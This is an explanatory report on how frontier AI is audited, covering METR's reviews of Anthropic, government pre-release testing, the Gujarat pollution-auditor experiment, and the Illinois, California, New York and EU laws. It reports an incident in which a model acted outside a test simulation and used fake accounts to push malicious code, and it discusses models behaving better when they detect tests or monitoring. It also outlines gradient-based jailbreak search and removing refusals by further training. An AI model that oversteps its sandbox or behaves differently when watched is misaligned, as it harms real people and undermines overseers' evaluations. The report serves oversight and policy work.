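An auditor with black-box access can only query the model. A single reply with working instructions for a nerve agent would prove that the model has a fault, but no number of safe replies can prove that it has none. If an auditor sends 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and every reply is safe, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because a model that fails that often would still pass with probability (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. At 100 million prompts a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. The estimate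 also doesn't cover attacks, because attackers don't pick their prompts at random.

A black-box tester cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a dangerous request fails, the tester may not be able to tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. The difference could matter a great deal, because a thief who stole the weights would have the model without the filter.

A system's replies to an auditor's queries are evidence about the system itself, whereas a document may describe what its author hoped the system would do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit, because it works on every kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues would not dispute that auditors need to run queries, but they argue that auditors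 need other things as well.

White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the ability to train the model further, and gradients, the calculations that training uses to decide which way to move each weight. An auditor can apply the same calculation to the prompt to find changes that would make a forbidden answer more likely. If the auditor adds a string of 20 tokens to a dangerous request and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one token in the string. A gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of each change, so the auditor can try the few hundred most promising, keep the best and repeat. The resulting string often looks like gibberish that a human tester would not think to type.

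Attackers can do some of this without the company's permission. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open-weight model and trying the results on those closed models. An auditor with only black-box access may therefore be no better equipped than a capable attacker.

Further training can also remove a model's refusals. An auditor who does this learns what the model could do for someone who stole it, or for a customer the company allows to retrain it.

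Casper and colleagues also hoped that auditors could use interpretability to find evidence that a model lacks a fault. For example, a model might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect replies and look for flattery. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's activations differ between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If no classifier could tell the two groups apart from these activations, the model would probably not be adapting its answers to their politics. This argument looks weaker now that the leading interpretability teams have largely stopped aiming for complete explanations, but the arguments based on attacks and further training don't depend on it.

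To answer questions that go beyond the model itself, auditors can use what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box access" to code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests. They can then trace a fault to the dataset or decision that caused it, and see what managers did when they learned of it. They can also concentrate on risks that the company has not tested. Technical help from the company's staff saves time, because finding the right settings for retraining a large model can take weeks or months.

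### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
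| AAL-2 | Examine risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Check more of the company's claims directly and take less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Investigate deeply enough to rule out any deception that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ most in how they deal with dishonesty. An auditor at AAL-1 could catch a mistake or an argument that does not follow, but a company that supplied doctored test results would have a good chance of escaping detection. At AAL-2, the auditor can compare documents with interviews and internal data, which makes a false story harder to maintain. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception by the company. To do that, auditors would probably need to be able to detect a hidden training run,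 and the methods for proving how a company used its chips are still experimental.

Audits at higher levels cost more, take longer and require auditors to look beyond the model, to information security, internal use and how executives make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

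Several of these researchers work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from the growth of auditing. But they set a demanding standard for their own profession, and most of what outsiders did in 2026 was still fairly shallow by that standard.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, with very different amounts of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument made sense but could not check the facts in it.

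Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also thought severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given how it had trained and tested the models. If a model did misbehave, the report argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered.

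METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, whatever their intentions. METR gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

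This is much less reassuring than "low" implies. Safeguards can improve as models do, but the protection that comes from models' limited capability shrinks with each new model. Anthropic had already reported in September that Mythos 5.1, a later model than those in the August report, was unusually good at completing hidden tasks undetected.

A reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on its survey of 16 employees and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported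 the model automating one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the review seems to have somewhat affected what the public could read.

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

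METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, mainly using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR estimated that the rate had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

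METR could also compare Anthropic's public wording with its private documents. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the same document to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Readers could easily have taken the public statement, though not false, to mean that the company was well below 2, a figure that matters for one of its own thresholds.

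METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, alongside the longer assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, though it may have been about to say so anyway.

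Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside reviewer, staff found a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

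Reviewers have also tested other companies' practices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman had three weeks of deep access to OpenAI and found new weaknesses in how it monitors its own agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems.

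The October review of Anthropic would probably reach AAL-1 at most, because METR relied on the company for nearly all the facts. The eleven-week assessment looks closer to AAL-2, but it covered only one question at one company.

### Government testing before release

Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US testing and standards centre CAISSI, also test frontier models by agreement with the companies. CAISSI was called CAISI until the US government began to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

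In 2025, OpenAI described how outside testers had examined its systems. It gave the American testers early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, so that they could learn how it worked. After the release, they combined two new flaws into an attack that could take over the computer the agent was using and that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also gave AISI versions of its models without the usual refusals, and unreleased versions of its safeguards, so that the British testers could look for ways to get the models to help with biological weapons.

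These results are useful, and the testers could not have got them all by buying a subscription. But a company has little reason to resist a repair that takes a day, so the results do not show what it would do if government testers found a fault that took six months to fix.

The tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test ran without the public version's safeguards in order to measure the model's full ability. AISI also deliberately gave the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the simulation in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's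 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI no longer provides internet access as standard. That makes the tests safer, but also less like the conditions in which attackers would use the model.

### Can auditors keep up?

To find the limit of a model's ability, a tester needs enough tasks that the model cannot do. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from the results. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

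By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. METR's preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 (2026) used the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including a version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

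Anthropic's own tests of automated research have the same problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in November that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". As public tests stop being informative, auditors have a greater need than in 2024 for internal records, such as those showing how much work staff hand over to AI and how often they have to correct it.

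Reviews also arrive late. METR's November verdict concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By the time of that verdict, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and four days later it published its system card for Mythos 5.2. An executive deciding whether to release a new model in November could learn something from a review of the July models, but probably not whether the new model was safe.

More staff would help. The eleven-week assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Anthropic's August report covers four kinds of threat, and a study of that size for each threat at each of five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) would take about 550 person-weeks, or more than ten years of one person's work. The cost would be trivial compared with what these companies spend on chips. Finding enough people with the right skills would be harder, because the companies want to hire them too.

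### When a model recognises the test

Test results can be misleading when a model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real tasks, detects a share r of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it detects. If it behaves in the other tests as it would in real use, testers will see it misbehave in (1 − r) × b of their tests.

Suppose an older model and its successor both misbehave 2% of the time in real use, but never when they recognise that they are being tested. If the older model recognises half its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If the successor recognises 90% of its tests, its measured rate is 0.2%. The successor looks five times safer, though it behaves the same in real use.

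Researchers cannot always tell whether a model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested. In follow-up work on the AISI incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about why. Better training would explain the improvement, but so would newer models' greater ability to notice tests. Anthropic's August assessment lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

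Auditors with white-box access can suppress the internal patterns linked to a model's recognition that it is being tested, then see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a good check, but it depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may disturb other behaviour.

Auditors can also study what models do during real work. In its June progress report, METR (2026) graded incidents by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user wanted and how deceptive it had been. Such records avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they include only the incidents someone noticed. A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test may also do so when it detects signs of monitoring.

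### The security objection

Companies have good reason to be careful about which auditors they let in, because each one with access to weights or training methods is another target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that let them run public models at its expense. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

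Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine the weights without taking them away. A company could keep the model on its own computers and let auditors send programs to run on it. The auditors might first develop their tests on a mock model, then run them on the real one.

The company would still have to limit what those programs return. A model's layers multiply a table of weights, W, by a list of activations, x. An auditor who could see x and the exact result, Wx, for enough independent inputs could solve for W with ordinary algebra. A table with 10,000 columns would need 10,000 such inputs, which is not many for a computer. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for companies to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute.

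A company could give auditors unrestricted access in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors already visit nuclear facilities in a similar way. Financial auditors also routinely see secrets, under contracts and laws that punish them for leaking or trading on what they learn. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them and they take what they know with them.

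These replies argue persuasively that an auditor can safely see the evidence, but they do not settle whether the auditor may publish it. METR could freely share its main conclusions from the eleven-week assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate aim, especially for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

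Brundage and colleagues accept some secrecy of this kind. Under their proposal, a company's board and executives would get the full audit, and the public might get a summary. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is less willing to rely on conclusions in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, and wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy good practices, independent scientists could reach their own views, and everyone could see which investigators were competent.

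How well a confidential audit works depends on the claim being checked. If an auditor confirms that a filter covered every account, most people can accept the answer without seeing the company's code. But there is no agreed method for judging whether catastrophic risk is low, so if that audit is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor's judgement as well as the company's.

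## Who pays and checks the auditors?

An auditor's judgement is harder to trust when the auditor depends on the company for its next contract. In most industries, the company that needs an audit chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and agrees what the auditor will examine. An auditor that writes a damaging report could lose that client and put off others. It could usually avoid this without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, running fewer checks or giving the company the benefit of the doubt in a close case.

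A company can also put pressure on an auditor without paying it. METR has said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. But METR cannot do the work unless the companies give it access, and they could choose another auditor next time. METR's reviews of Anthropic have been blunt, so this pressure does not seem to have had much effect so far. It might matter more to a new organisation that needed its first big client.

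### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, a court order has required many of the more polluting plants there to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to conduct audits.

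*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to plants and auditors, an audit report could cost as little as $200. The average price was about $480, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile factory cost about $800, so presumably some auditors were making up their numbers.

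The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor it had to accept. They paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.

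In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. This let them combine errors for different pollutants into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

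Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' numbers clustered just below the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a spotless result.

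| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as narrowly passing. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing more honest firms.

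Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. That figure is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator was most likely to act on it. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, but it did so in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

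Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. They warned that the effect might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They roughly estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in its rules.

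### What financial auditing needed

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. Financial auditing works this way, and its history shows how far other safeguards can make up for the resulting conflict of interest.

The energy trader Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved financial statements that hid large debts in partnerships, some of them run by Enron's finance chief. When an Andersen specialist objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the specialist off the account. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

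Andersen staff destroyed thousands of documents about Enron, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, cites Andersen's collapse as a reason to trust auditors, since one fraud can destroy a firm. But Andersen already had a valuable reputation to protect when it approved Enron's accounts. The partners in charge of a very large client may care more about keeping that client than about a small risk to the whole firm.

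Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, and it can investigate and fine those firms. Every year its inspectors re-examine some of the audits done by the largest firms. Listed companies provide most of the board's budget through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on auditors' goodwill. The law also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and put those companies' independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted a rule requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt one.

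Companies therefore still choose and pay their auditors, with mixed results. In 46% of the audits that the board inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors often pick the riskiest audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Weak evidence also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. KPMG undermined the inspections by hiring people from the board who passed on secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised some of that work, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The case is a good argument for the unannounced visits used in Gujarat.

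Financial auditors also have detailed rules for counting revenue and debt, but AI auditors have nothing comparable. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois was the first US state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

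Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor and can replace one who writes an unfavorable report. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the act does not define a financial interest, and it does not expressly ban auditors from selling advice to the same developer or reviewing controls they helped to design.

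The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The act does not specifically mention access to the models. For security, the developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are understandable, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to show later how it reached its conclusions.

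The audit covers the duties in one section of the act. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on its models when it releases them, and make no materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The duty not to mislead could be the most useful. To check it, an auditor would need to compare public claims with private records, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was closer to 2 than its public wording suggested.

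An auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass by fully complying with weak rules. The audit also does not have to cover the act's rules on reporting serious incidents to the state, which are in a different section.

The auditor's report must describe any material breaches and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the audit method, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while it offers the model and for five years afterward. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

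State officials also receive a redacted copy. A separate clause exempts any unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to see some. But the act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report. If a company redacted an embarrassing finding by claiming it was a trade secret, the state might not find out.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping an audit, and the developer can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. At its latest revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who files a false report, and it does not require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work.

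Anthropic had some influence on Illinois's audit rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that after Anthropic and others raised concerns, lawmakers clarified auditors' qualifications, what audits contain and how company secrets are protected. Anthropic may well have sensible views on all three, but it was commenting on the rules for its own auditors.

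The act also requires large developers to share the state's costs of administering the law. Lawmakers could remove part of the conflict by having Illinois collect auditors' fees from developers in the same way, then choose and pay the auditors itself.

### California will register auditors

California has done almost the reverse of Illinois. Two laws it completed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

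The stricter law, whose final text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that California had no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement for frontier developers. The registry may therefore have little effect on those developers at first.

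Its independence rules are much more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review their own work, and nobody may work on the audit of a company where they are negotiating for a job or held a relevant one in the past 12 months. Auditors must state what they did not examine and where they lacked evidence, and keep their records for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry.

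An earlier version of the bill prohibited auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law prohibits this only during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer can therefore apply soon after finishing the report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead of those listed in the law. The auditor gives its report to the company, which is not legally required to publish it.

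The other law, SB 813, gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the criteria. These auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fees cannot depend on the result. As CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows, the law explicitly says no developer has to hire these auditors.

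Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an advocacy group, as the bill's source. The bill was originally much more ambitious. In its 2025 form, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models as safe, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law includes neither proposal. It lets a court consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

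Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "landmark law" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That seems generous for a law that mostly tells an agency to write criteria. Dropping the legal protection was probably wise, though, because a company that could choose its certifier and use the certificate in court would have had an even stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier.

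Virginia is still at the study stage. Under HB 797, a legislative commission is to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

None of the laws in force adopts the main reforms that worked in Gujarat.

| Reform in Gujarat | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | No, the developer chooses | No, the company chooses |
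| A central fund pays | No, the developer pays | No, the company may pay |
| Someone repeats a sample of the work | Not required | Not required, but the state can investigate complaints |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No | No |

### Random assignment or established firms

Anthropic has proposed assigning auditors to developers at random. Google has proposed using established audit firms, which would first check whether a company had followed its own process. The two proposals address different problems, and a government could combine them by assigning established firms at random.

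Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, but the Gujarat evidence supports it only in combination with some of the other reforms. Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment is not enough if the fee is too low to cover the work, and that without re-checks an auditor could take a side payment. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client's business takes time to learn. This would surely apply to a frontier developer, whose tests and internal tools are unfamiliar to most outsiders.

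Repeating an audit might be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect. A saved copy of a model's weights does not change, so a second team could rerun the same test on it months later, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day and two honest readings can differ. The second team could also search the same logs to confirm that a filter had covered every account. But two competent reviewers could still disagree about whether the overall risk of a catastrophe was low, and nobody could fairly reward one of them for being more accurate.

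Google's plan would be quicker to start because large accounting firms already have the staff and methods to test whether a company does what its policies require. They might have found the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a market with a few big firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, but they cite recent American history as evidence that concern for reputation is not enough without oversight. A company can also follow a bad process faithfully, so checking process has the same weakness as the Illinois audit.

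The White House Accord leaves all these choices open. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence, who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the criticism is correct. Desai wants minimum qualifications, clear methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality. These would all help, but none would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own assessor.

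### Are there enough auditors?

Desai argues that AI audits need the expertise of both technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how people attack them, and professional auditors, who know how to test a company's controls and weigh evidence. Few people have both kinds of expertise. Illinois lets an audit firm hire or contract specialists in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by adding a small technical team.

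The Illinois audits would need a manageable number of people. If each audit took as much work as METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, about 27 person-weeks, auditing five developers would take 135 person-weeks a year, or about three full-time staff. Repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would add only 27 person-weeks. Audits that judged whether the models were safe would take far more work, and assigning auditors at random would make little difference if only two or three organisations could do them.

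Requiring auditors to be independent makes the shortage worse. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the developers, and some still own shares in them. California's 12-month rule would bar recent staff from auditing their old employer, and its general ban on conflicts of interest should exclude people with large shareholdings. Illinois requires audit firms to disclose their staff's conflicts but does not explicitly bar shareholders from working on the audit.

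Better pay would help attract auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than the researchers could use, partly because it paid well. A common fund could also pay AI auditors well, but training new ones will probably take years.

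## What do the laws on frontier AI require?

Until Illinois's first compulsory audits begin in 2028, the laws on frontier AI depend mainly on what companies write about themselves. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

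The American laws are very similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those of California, New York and Illinois, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the differences between those two states' laws "minor but meaningful". The EU's rules are stricter in several ways, especially in the powers they give officials.

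| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| Heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | All developers of these models |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
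| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who the laws cover

SB 53 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

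Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would have much lighter duties. It would have to publish a short report when it released a model, tell the state about serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. But the state could not fine it for failing to make these reports, because the law's fines apply only to large developers.

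New York's legislature originally chose a narrower set of models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the bill covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, until negotiators replaced much of its text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the final version identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing.

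The EU AI Act's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation that it considers just as capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training ends.

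### How a leading model can fall below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these had advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted operations as SB 53 does, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under California law.

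SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes toward its threshold of 10^26. If a model's first training run takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would leave it below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25. With 5 × 10^25 instead, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. A successor made by training the covered model further would inherit that total, so it would be above the threshold even if the update were small.

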